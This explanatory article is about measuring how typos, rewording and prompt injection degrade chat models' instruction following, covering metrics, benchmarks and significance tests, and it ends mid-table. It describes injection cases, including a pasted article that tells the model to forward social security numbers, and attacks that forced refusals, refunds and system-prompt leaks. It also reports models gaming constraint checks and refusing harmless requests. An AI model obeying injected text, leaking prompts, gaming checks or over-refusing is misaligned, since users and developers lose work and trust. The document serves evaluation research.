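# Measuring how adversarial text degrades instruction following in chat models

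## What counts as following an instruction, and what counts as an adversarial input?

A chat model is a program that replies to written messages, usually by at least attempting what they ask, such as summarising a document, answering a question, writing code or operating other software. Adding certain text to a prompt, or changing the prompt's wording, can make the model refuse a harmless request, invent an answer, do a different task or produce almost nothing. An adversarial input is text that a person or a search procedure has chosen to make the model fail. Much of the research on such inputs concerns jailbreaks, which get a model to produce harmful material that it would normally refuse to write. A smaller body of work measures how much adversarial inputs reduce a model's ordinary usefulness.

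### How a chat model learns to comply and to refuse

Every chat model contains a language model that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. Perplexity, a measure calculated from the same probabilities, is low for text the model rates as likely, such as ordinary prose, and high for a string of random symbols.

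*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical training sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of internet text of mixed quality. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering requests. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good example replies. Next, people compare alternative replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The stages after pre-training are together called post-training.

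Models also learn to refuse during post-training. For some requests, the example replies decline, and human raters prefer replies that decline. The model has to generalise both compliance and refusal from a limited number of cases, so it can refuse requests it should follow or follow requests it should refuse.

### Whose instructions count

The user's message is often only a small part of the prompt. The application's developer usually puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions about the model's job and manner. Earlier messages come next, followed by any text the software has fetched. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Web browsers and other tools add their output in much the same way. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues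 trace many security problems to that design, because anyone who can supply data can also insert instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

Other models may work alongside the chat model. A guard model classifies prompts or replies as acceptable or harmful so that the application can block the harmful ones, so a refusal the user sees may not come from the chat model. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers use to label or score another model's replies, because reading thousands of them by hand is slow. Both guard models and judges can make mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can also target guard models, and that a guard may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

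When a prompt contains instructions from several sources, "following the instruction" requires a rule for which one to follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each instruction a privilege, or level of authority, based on how much the system's designer trusts its source. The usual order puts the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, uses a finer ranking. Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, then system messages, developers, users and finally defaults that context can override. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some.

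OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent as the first of five core values, so the model should respond to more than the wording of a request. The revision keeps the earlier ranking in updated form, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice.

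One of the 2025 examples shows why the ranking matters for measurement. A developer asks the model to answer YES or NO to whether a comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and ends with a line telling language models that it is not spam. The right reply is YES. A model that replied NO would be obeying an instruction in the comment that does not count. Instruction following therefore means producing the response that the legitimate request asks for, including its stated constraints.

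But a model should sometimes follow instructions in quoted text. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a customer service model to take only style preferences from a block of text the customer wrote. The block contains instructions to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The correct reply includes the thank-you and declines the customer's request for free shipping. OpenAI also marks a reply without the thank-you as a violation.

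Trained models fall short of this intended behaviour, and adversarial inputs exploit the gaps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the shortfall: training cannot cover every situation, it sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong thing, and a model can produce the right output in training for reasons that don't hold in unfamiliar situations.

### One request, six outcomes

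Suppose a user pastes in a notice from a swimming pool and asks for a summary in exactly three bullet points. The pool will close from 3 to 14 March for heating repairs, members can use the Northfield pool with the same card, and lessons will move there at their usual times.

| Outcome | The reply | Does it follow the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Three bullets: the closure, the use of Northfield, the lessons | Yes |
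| Refusal | A statement that the model cannot help with this notice | No |
| Invented content | Three bullets, one of which promises members a refund | No |
| Different task | A French translation of the notice | No |
| Broken format | An accurate summary in one paragraph | In content yes, in form no |
| Near-empty output | A single word, or nothing | No |

Five of the six replies violate the request, to very different degrees. A human reader would hardly mind the single paragraph, but it could break an application that expects three separate items. The invented refund is worse and harder to catch, because the reply has the right length, topic and format, and only someone who checks it against the notice will spot the problem. Researchers call such invented content a hallucination. The outcomes can also overlap, since a French translation could contain a made-up refund.

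Refusing to summarise a pool notice is over-refusal because the request is harmless and the model should have carried it out. But the same refusal could be correct in another application. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app whose user asks for the sports news. The model should politely decline because the developer set it up for cooking. By that reasoning, it should also decline to summarise the pool notice, and even a perfect three-bullet summary would be a mistake. The model should also refuse requests for seriously harmful help. If an instruction is impossible to carry out, for example because the user forgot to paste the notice, the model should say so and do whatever part it can.

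OpenAI also gives examples of wrong refusals. A shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model replies that it can't help. Another user types "legal insider trading" and gets a lecture on why insider trading is illegal, although company insiders can trade lawfully if they follow the rules. A refusal rate, the share of replies that decline, doesn't separate these from correct refusals unless someone first works out which requests deserved an answer.

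When a researcher alters a prompt, a fair test requires task preservation, which means that the altered prompt still specifies the same task and contains what the model needs to do it. If the alteration deletes the closure dates, for example, a summary without them is not a failure.

### Noise, searched wording and competing instructions

Users often write text that causes models trouble by accident, when they mistype words, paste in stray characters or phrase things oddly. To study this noise, researchers sample errors of the kind people make and average the model's score over them. The average estimates how well the model will work for ordinary users.

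To search for worst-case wording, a person or a program tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the ones on which the model does worst. Some of the results are gibberish, while others look like normal typing errors. The same misspelling can count as noise in one study and as an adversarial input in another, depending on whether it came from a search. A search finds something close to the model's lowest score, so it shows how badly the model can fail but gives little information about how often it does. Sometimes the search yields a trigger, a short span of text that causes failure when inserted into a prompt. A universal trigger works across many prompts.

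Text can also compete with the request, which is called prompt injection. Suppose the pool notice ended with a line telling any AI system to write a poem about the sea instead. The wording is ordinary, and the attack works only if the model can understand it. Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection direct when the system's main user tries to override more trusted instructions, such as the developer's, and indirect when a third party plants the text in something the model will process. Indirect injection matters more for lost usefulness, because the user has made a legitimate request and is often the one who suffers.

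*IH-Benchmark* (2026) includes tests of this situation, in which the user's request is benign and the conflicting instruction is in a tool's output. Every model receives the same prewritten conversation, up to and including the tool's response, before its first reply. Any difference in the results therefore comes from how the models handle the conflict, not from what they looked up.

These categories overlap in practice, since an attacker can use a search to find the most effective wording for an injection. An attacker can also poison training data to plant a weakness before anyone uses the model, but that is a separate problem and is measured differently.

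### Who writes the text and what they can see

Users control their own messages, while outsiders can often control a web page, an email or a shared document that the model will later process. Users sometimes paste outsiders' text into their messages. OpenAI describes a user who copies an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it, without noticing a final line instructing the model to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. In the reply OpenAI endorses, the model drafts the email, points out the odd line and asks whether the user meant to include it. A scorer should not count that question as a refusal or as a different task.

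Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. With white-box access, they have its weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate which changes to a text would make a given failure more likely. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and look at the outputs. Gray-box access lies in between, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term to cover access to logits, the raw scores from which a model's token probabilities are calculated. The terms are not entirely settled. For Vassilev and colleagues, ordinary query access may or may not include token probabilities, so it is safer to check what a study's attacker could see than to rely on the label.

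Keeping a model's weights secret gives only partial protection, because some attacks transfer, meaning that text found with full access to an open model also works on a closed one. Still, the success rate in a white-box experiment, where the attacker has a copy of the model, may be much higher than an outsider could achieve against a commercial service.

### Goals other than harmful content

In early 2024 most attacks on chat models still aimed to get past safety training. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* what else the search methods used in such attacks could achieve. They worked mainly on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, with full access to its weights, and changed the search objective between experiments.

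Several of their objectives match the outcomes in the pool example. One search was for text that would produce a refusal whatever came before it. Another found 16-token strings that made the model end its reply immediately, across requests drawn at random from a public set of instructions. A third lengthened the average reply from 128 tokens to 6,019. The team also got the model to state falsehoods and then elaborate on them. A chatbot for a mock car dealer, instructed never to give refunds, offered a full refund in every trial. Other strings made the model repeat its confidential system prompt, including prompts not used in the search, with a success rate of about 90%.

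Attack success rate normally means the share of eligible items on which an attack causes the intended failure. Geiping and colleagues instead calculated their percentage by sampling 50 replies to each adversarial prompt and averaging how much of the target text appeared in them, so partial matches raise it.

In one failed experiment, researchers searched for text that would make a list of standard refusal phrases unlikely, hoping that the model would then comply with harmful requests. The model kept refusing, but in mock-Shakespearean English. Anyone who counted refusals by looking for the standard phrases would have wrongly recorded a large drop in refusals.

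These success rates are out of date, because the model is from 2023 and the team ran it with a system prompt that Meta later dropped for causing too many refusals of benign requests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so those tests no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI responded by training another model to search for new failures.

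## How is a loss of instruction following calculated?

Researchers score a model's responses to a set of ordinary prompts to get a clean baseline, then score its responses to the same prompts with the adversarial text added. The size of the reported loss depends on the attack, how the researchers score each response, and how they compare the two sets of scores.

### Rules, reference answers, keywords and judges

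A rule-based check is a short program that tests something countable, such as whether a response has three bullet points. It returns the same result every time and takes almost no computation, but it only works for requirements that a program can check.

Answer matching compares the response with a known correct answer. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses two standard versions, exact match and F1. Suppose someone asks when the swimming pool's closure ends, the reference answer is "14 March", and the model replies "on 14 March". Exact match gives no credit. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Two of the reply's three words are in the reference (a precision of 2/3) and both of the reference's words are in the reply (a recall of 1), so F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8. An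 attack that only made a model wordier would therefore lower both scores, even if every answer stayed correct.

Researchers mostly count refusals with a program that searches each response for a list of phrases such as "I cannot help". This method would miss the mock-Shakespearean refusals in Geiping and colleagues' experiment, and it might count a letter of apology that the user had asked for as a refusal.

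An LLM judge can assess things the other methods can't, such as tone or whether a summary is accurate, but it is less reliable. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) scored identical responses with three judges. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) checked its judge against human annotators and got an F1 of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A study of attacks should at least use the same judge for the clean and attacked responses. Even then, the judge's errors may not cancel out, because an attack can produce unusual responses that the judge scores badly.

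### IFEval

The best-known rule-based test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a program can check. The constraints cover keywords, length, the language of the response, letter case, commas, how the response begins and ends, and formatting such as bullet points or JSON. To write the prompts, the team attached one to three random constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 305 prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, which makes 834 constraints in all.

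IFEval measures prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, each in a strict and a loose version. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts.

Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring allows for responses that follow the instruction but fail the check because of an addition, such as "Sure, here it is:" above valid JSON. The program uses three edits: removing the asterisks used for bold and italics, removing the first line, and removing the last line. Applying every combination of these edits, including none, gives eight versions of the response, and a constraint counts as met if any of them passes.

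The sample prompt in UK Government BEIS's *IFEval*, an implementation of the test, has three constraints, on commas, highlighted sections and the number of words. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the pool notice in at least 60 words, with no commas and at least two phrases highlighted with asterisks. The model writes "Sure, here is your summary:" on the first line. The text below it has 57 words, two highlighted phrases and no commas.

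| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60 words | Met, with 62 words | Met by the original |
| No commas | Not met, because of "Sure," | Met without the first line |
| Two highlighted phrases | Met | Met by the original |
| **Instruction-level result** | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Prompt-level result** | Fail | Pass |

Without its first line, the response is only 57 words long, so no single version of it meets all three constraints, yet it passes under loose scoring. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can wrongly pass responses, and treat it as a supplement to the strict score.

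The result depends on which score is used. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level with strict scoring and 85.4% at the instruction level with loose scoring. Later papers differ in which score they report. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only the prompt-level strict score, while the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) averages all four scores, which would be 81.3% for GPT-4.

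### What the rules cannot see

IFEval's programs check only the constraints in a request. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. A response naming the wrong person would pass, and so would "I can't help with that". A refusal satisfies most constraints that only forbid something, such as using commas or exceeding a word limit, so an attack that made a model refuse every request would not reduce its IFEval score to zero.

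Models also pass instruction checks with useless answers when there is no attacker. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, compared answers to the same request with and without an added constraint. Three LLM judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's unconstrained answer 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

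Training can make this worse. Developers sometimes use the checking programs as the reward in reinforcement learning. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on five small-model set-ups, the average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, scored format and correctness separately on mathematics problems. One existing method, which increases the model's attention to the instruction, raised format accuracy from 79.2% to 99.2% but cut the share of correct answers from 82.7% to 48.1%, a loss that the format score alone would not have shown.

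Compliance with some instructions can't be checked from the response alone. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. The final text can look the same whether or not the model did so.

### What newer benchmarks score

IFEval no longer separates the strongest models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on it. Developers may have trained their models on the same 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with IFBench, which combines 300 prompts from real users with 58 new constraint types, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50%. IFBench keeps IFEval's strict and loose scoring, though,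 and still doesn't check whether the response is any good, so DeepSeek's five numbers passed.

Other benchmarks do score the content. For AdvancedIF, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had human experts write 1,645 prompts, each with a checklist of up to 20 criteria. Many of the prompts involve long conversations or system prompts. An LLM judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets them all. GPT-5 had the best average at 77.9%. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so the clean scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary requests. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) has more criteria per prompt, with 1,559 expert criteria for 75 prompts.

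ComplexIF, from Xu and colleagues, scores one set of tasks with programs and another mainly with an LLM judge. The user adds constraints over several turns, and the final response must satisfy all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models tested, did so on 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. The team kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts. This filter is useful for anyone planning to add an attack, because a model would fail an impossible task with or without the attack.

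LIFT-Bench, from Goldstein and colleagues, gives partial credit. The model drafts a document from an outline, and most constraints apply to a single section. Content makes up most of the score, so a neatly formatted but empty document scores close to zero.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the same weakness causes a larger relative loss in pass rate when a prompt has more constraints. Suppose an attack lowers the chance of meeting each constraint from 95% to 90%, independently of the others. The pass rate for a prompt with one constraint then has a relative loss of about 5%, while the pass rate for a prompt with ten falls from 60% to 35%, a relative loss of about 40%.

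### One experiment, several percentages

The calculations below use invented results from a test of a model on 200 prompts. A response passes if it meets every constraint.

| | Pass under attack | Fail under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass clean** | 104 | 56 | 160 |
| **Fail clean** | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| **Total** | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Utility is the model's score on harmless tasks under each task's own scoring rule, here the share of prompts passed. The team could summarise the damage in three ways:

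- **Absolute change in utility** = score under attack − clean score = 56% − 80% = **−24 percentage points**
- **Performance drop rate** = (clean score − score under attack) ÷ clean score = (80 − 56) ÷ 80 = **30%**
- **Restricted attack success rate** = clean passes that fail under attack ÷ all clean passes = 56 ÷ 160 = **35%**

Three papers could therefore correctly report 24, 30 and 35 from the same responses. The absolute change gives the net number of extra failures per hundred requests. The drop rate expresses the loss as a share of the model's original score. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to compare tasks as different as translation and grammar checking. However, the drop rate hides the starting point, so a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 4% to 2% are both drops of 50%. It can also be negative, when the altered prompts work better than the originals.

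The restricted success rate is higher than the drop rate here because it ignores the eight prompts that passed only under attack. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (2024) presents the two calculations as equivalent, and they are under its definition of accuracy under attack, which counts only the 104 prompts that passed both with and without the attack. The two calculations differ under the usual definition, which counts all 112 prompts that passed under attack.

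Sometimes papers use the same name for different calculations. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines attack success rate as the difference in accuracy, which would be 24 points here. The formula in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023), if one sums its numerator and denominator separately, divides all failures under attack by the number of clean passes. That gives 88 ÷ 160, or 55%, but the 88 failures include 32 prompts that the model also failed without the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates involve rates that aren't comparable. They were writing mainly about jailbreaks, but the same problem affects measurements of instruction following.

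Papers can also calculate the drop from different scores. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) calculates the drop rate from ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the same order in the output. A 30% drop in ROUGE-L doesn't mean 30% fewer good answers.

It is also unsafe to calculate a drop rate for each prompt and average the results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%, so a few improvements can dominate the average. For the eight prompts that went from fail to pass, the calculation would require dividing by zero. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the average score over all items. They also report an instruction discrimination rate, which compares accuracy on the user's question with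 accuracy on an injected one.

Totals don't show how many individual results changed. If 88 former passes had failed and all 40 former failures had passed, the change would still be −24 points and the drop rate still 30%, but the restricted success rate would be 55%. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a paper reports all four counts.

### Could the drop be chance?

Because the model faces the same prompts with and without the attack, the team can compare results prompt by prompt. McNemar's test ignores the 136 prompts whose result stayed the same. It asks whether the other 64 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The formula in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives

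(|56 − 8| − 1)² ÷ (56 + 8) = 47² ÷ 64 ≈ 34.5

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value as high as 34.5 would come up by chance about four times in a billion. The −1 is a small correction because prompts come in whole numbers. *TEMPER* (2026), which tests whether emotional wording hurts a model's reasoning, omits this correction, which would give 36 here. The approximation is less reliable when few results change, so *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, calculates the exact probability when fewer than 25 do.

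A bootstrap interval gives a plausible range for the size of the effect. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the change. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the invented data, the same draws give a range of about −31 to −17 points for the change and roughly 21% to 38% for the drop rate. The program has to keep each prompt's clean and attacked results together, because treating them as unrelated samples would widen the interval for the change to about −33 to −15 points.

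A team that tries many attacks also needs to allow for chance results. With twenty useless attacks, on average one would look significant at the 5% level. *C2-Faith* (2026), a study of LLM judges, uses the common remedy of dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests.

These calculations treat each prompt's result as fixed, but chat models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run variation from the variation that comes from using a limited sample of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the run-to-run variation. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant with one run per problem and no pairing. With pairing and averaging,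 2 to 4 points is enough. Goldstein and colleagues ran each LIFT-Bench item eight times.

Run-to-run variation is a particular problem for the restricted success rate. Suppose that, without any attack, 140 of the 200 prompts always pass, 20 always fail and 40 pass half the time. The team runs the clean prompts twice. On average, 160 pass each time, with ten going from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass. The drop rate is about zero, as it should be. But the restricted success rate counts only the prompts that go from pass to fail, so it is about 6% (10 of 160) even though there was no attack. A second clean run would show how much of the 35% to discount.

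### Average and worst case

Many studies try several attacks and must also choose how to combine the results. Suppose five attacks each break 56 (35%) of the 160 prompts that the model passed without adversarial text. The average success rate is 35%. A per-item worst case, which counts a prompt as lost if any of the five attacks breaks it, depends on how much the attacks overlap. It is also 35% if they all break the same 56 prompts, but about 88% if each breaks a random 35% independently of the others.

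The average estimates the damage from an attack picked at random from the five. The 88% applies to an attacker who can try all five on every prompt and keep whichever works. An attacker who must choose one of the five in advance and use it on every prompt can reach at most 35%, the result for the best single attack.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, show that average and worst-case performance can differ widely even with harmless rewording. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request and had GPT-4 compare a model's responses with GPT-4's own. Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, had an average win rate of 29.2% across the original requests and their paraphrases. Its win rate was 9.4% when only the worst wording of each request was counted and 54.9% when only the best was.

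Adding attacks can only lower a worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so the score means little unless the paper reports how many attacks the team tried. The same is true of adding prompt versions in Dong and colleagues' stricter version of IFEval, which requires a model to pass ten related versions of each prompt. Chance failures also lower worst-case scores. If the team ran the 200 clean prompts ten times and kept each one's worst result, nearly all of the 40 unreliable prompts would fail at least once, and the score would fall from 80% to about 70% without any attack. To avoid counting this drop as attack damage, the team can pick the worst attack for each prompt on one set of runs and measure its effect on another.

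## How much do typing errors and rewording reduce instruction following?

Typing errors and rewording are the mildest inputs studied in this field, and the ones ordinary users produce most often. Most researchers who study them add errors at random or ask a language model to rephrase a prompt, so their results mainly describe the effects of noise. A deliberate search can do more harm, for instance by finding rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead the model to invent an answer, or triggers that work across many prompts.

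### Early tests

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, ran one of the first tests, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They used AdvGLUE, a set of classification questions with typos, distracting sentences and hand-written changes. ChatGPT's attack success rate ranged from 18.0% to 39.9% across five tasks, lower than that of the nine other models. These rates have no baseline from unaltered questions. Each rate is evidently just the share of altered questions that the model got wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway, because random guessing has a rate of 50% on most of the two-answer tasks and 66.7% on the three-answer ones. The samples were also small, with 78 to 148 questions per task, because OpenAI did not yet offer ChatGPT through a programming interface.

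Later in 2023, Zhu and colleagues altered the instruction itself by putting typos into words, replacing words with near-synonyms, adding irrelevant text, and rewriting whole prompts in a different style. The near-synonyms did the most damage, according to the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024). The team originally called its benchmark PromptBench, and many papers still do, but that name now refers to a software library, *PromptBench* (2023), which includes the same seven attack methods.

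Those tests used standard language-processing tasks. In *E-Bench*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested the kind of request people make in conversation. They took 805 prompts from an existing test and paraphrased some, shortened others, made others more colloquial, and added typing errors to the rest, about one every ten words. They reviewed every altered prompt by hand. GPT-4 judged whether responses from six models beat a reference response from an older model. Rewording lowered the average win rate from 81.4% to 76.3%, and typing errors lowered it from 82.7% to 70.8%.

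GPT-4's score fell by 1.2 points when prompts were paraphrased, 5.3 points when they had typing errors, and 37 points when they had both. However, the team tested typing errors alone on a different set of prompts, so it is hard to know how much of the 37-point drop came from combining the two.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why rewording hurt Llama-2-chat-7B, a small open model that lost 10.6 points. They read the cases where its response had beaten the reference before the rewording and lost to it afterwards. The model now most often objected that something in the prompt was factually wrong, and next most often declined on ethical grounds. GPT-4 did not show this pattern. The team suspected that the smaller model had overfitted to the original prompts or that its safety training was too sensitive.

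### Typing errors and second-language style, separately and together

In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used four versions of the same prompts: clean English, English with typing errors, English imitating the style of people who write it as a second language, and English with both changes.

A rule-based program produces the second-language style by dropping articles, simplifying sentences, and changing word order, verb agreement and vocabulary. It has eight settings, based on first languages including Arabic and Spanish. A second program makes typing errors by inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing characters, using the keyboard layout to pick likely replacements. Liu and colleagues ran it at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and describe 0.7 as a severe stress test, well beyond everyday typing. They do not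 claim that either program reproduces how real people write.

They tested four models on six benchmarks. Three have fixed answers: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). Of the other three, MT-Bench uses an LLM judge to score conversations from 0 to 5, and AlpacaFarm uses a judge to compare each response with a reference. On the last, IFEval, they passed a response only if it met every constraint.

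On IFEval, severe typing errors lowered every model's score more than the second-language style did. The last column gives the performance drop rate, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Clean | Second-language style | Severe typing errors | Drop rate from typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.784 | 0.643 | 0.529 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.747 | 0.741 | 0.555 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.567 | 0.502 | 0.434 | 23% |
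| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 0.560 | 0.502 | 0.377 | 33% |

GPT-5.2's clean score is surprisingly low, because the older GPT-5 scored 95.9% in Dong and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues limited most responses to 256 tokens, or about 200 words, while some IFEval prompts ask for at least 400 words. A model would fail those prompts in any condition. The comparison between conditions is still fair because the limit was the same throughout, but the scores understate what GPT-5.2 can normally do.

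To see whether the two kinds of change make each other worse, the team calculated an interaction score:

δ = (loss from second-language style + loss from typing errors) − loss from both together

An interaction score of zero means the separate losses add up to the combined loss. A positive score means the combination does less damage than that sum, and a negative score means it does more. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% of the clean GSM8K problems, 71.7% in the Arabic-based style, 91.0% with severe typing errors and 64.6% with both. The separate losses of 25.1 and 5.8 points add up to 30.9, slightly less than the combined loss of 32.2, so the interaction score is −1.3 points.

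On IFEval, the departure from additivity averaged 0.010, or one point, across models, styles and typo rates, with a standard deviation of 0.054. GSM8K and HellaSwag were also close to additive. MMLU had a positive average, mostly because of LLaMA-3-8B, at 0.112. On MT-Bench, which has a longer scale, the models ranged from +0.123 for Qwen to −0.149 for DeepSeek. AlpacaFarm averaged −0.018. None of these results resembles the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw when they combined paraphrasing with typing errors.

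Liu and colleagues use the interaction score only as a description, because benchmark scores have limits. On a four-option test, a model that guesses gets about a quarter of the answers right. If one change has already pushed a model most of the way down to that level, a second change can't lower its accuracy much further, so the interaction score comes out positive even if the model handles the combination no better.

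### Worse obedience or lost information?

A typing error can also destroy part of the request. To find out how often this happened, the researchers compared a sample of altered prompts with the originals. They counted a prompt's core content as preserved only if the altered version kept both the overall meaning and the information needed for the task. Two people rated each prompt independently, and a third settled disagreements.

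With typing errors alone, the core content was judged to be preserved in 88.3% of prompts at the lowest error rate, 76.7% at the middle rate and 63.3% at the highest. The IFEval losses in the table come from the highest rate, at which more than a third of the sampled prompts no longer fully specified the original task.

Lost information could account for the whole drop in IFEval scores, even if the models followed the surviving instructions as well as before. Suppose GPT-5.2 failed every prompt whose core content was lost and did as well as before on the rest. Its score would be 0.784 × 0.633, or about 0.50, which is lower than the 0.529 it actually scored. For the other three models, this rough calculation also gives a score lower than the actual one.

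Lost content probably doesn't account for the whole drop in IFEval scores, because a prompt can lose important content and still keep the constraints that IFEval checks. The second-language prompts suggest that this is common. Raters found core content preserved in only 60.0% to 73.3% of them, depending on the setting, yet DeepSeek's IFEval score hardly changed. The audit was also small, with only five of its 45 source prompts taken from IFEval, and the percentages are averages over all six benchmarks.

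Typing errors cause a further problem on IFEval because many of its checks look for exact text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the pool notice that includes the word "heating", and an error turns this into "heatign". The program still checks for "heating", so a model will pass if it corrects the spelling and fail if it copies the error. If an error removed a digit from "at least 60 words", the model could obey the new number and still fail. Liu and colleagues suggest that altered keywords are one reason typing errors lower scores so much on this benchmark.

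GPT-5.2's other results fit that explanation. The same severe typing errors that lowered its IFEval score by 25.5 points lowered its GSM8K score by 5.8 and its AlpacaFarm score, for which a judge compares whole responses, by less than one. If the errors had made the model generally worse at following instructions, its AlpacaFarm score should have fallen further. However, AlpacaFarm is an insensitive test here, because GPT-5.2 scored above 0.9 against the reference with or without the errors.

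The best way to separate the two explanations would be to rescore the models using only prompts that human readers judge to be intact, which Liu and colleagues suggest for future work. Until someone does this, the fall from 0.784 to 0.529 is best read as the effect of damaged prompts, including any information they lost. It does not measure a change in the models' willingness or ability to follow instructions.

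MT-Bench has a different weakness, its LLM judge. The team compared the judge's scores with human scores for 96 responses and found a rank correlation of only 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The judge was off by 0.90 points on average, which is more than the 0.22 to 0.52 points by which severe typing errors lowered the models' scores.

The MT-Bench judge's errors may not have been random, in which case they wouldn't mostly cancel out over many responses. In the audit, the judge scored responses to clean prompts 0.37 points higher than people did, and responses to prompts with typing errors 0.32 points lower. A bias like that would create an apparent loss of 0.69 points even if quality didn't change, which is more than any of the four models lost. The audit had only 24 responses per condition, and different ones in each, so it can't establish that the judge was biased in this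 way, but it does make the MT-Bench losses hard to rely on. The AlpacaFarm judge agreed with people on 69 of 96 comparisons.

### Ten versions of the same request

Tests that reword a prompt can avoid much of the damage that typing errors do to it. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ by having a language model write nine "cousin prompts" for each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each kind below. The examples start from a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep. The last column gives the share of groups in which GPT-5 passed the original and all three new versions.

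| Kind of change | Example | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
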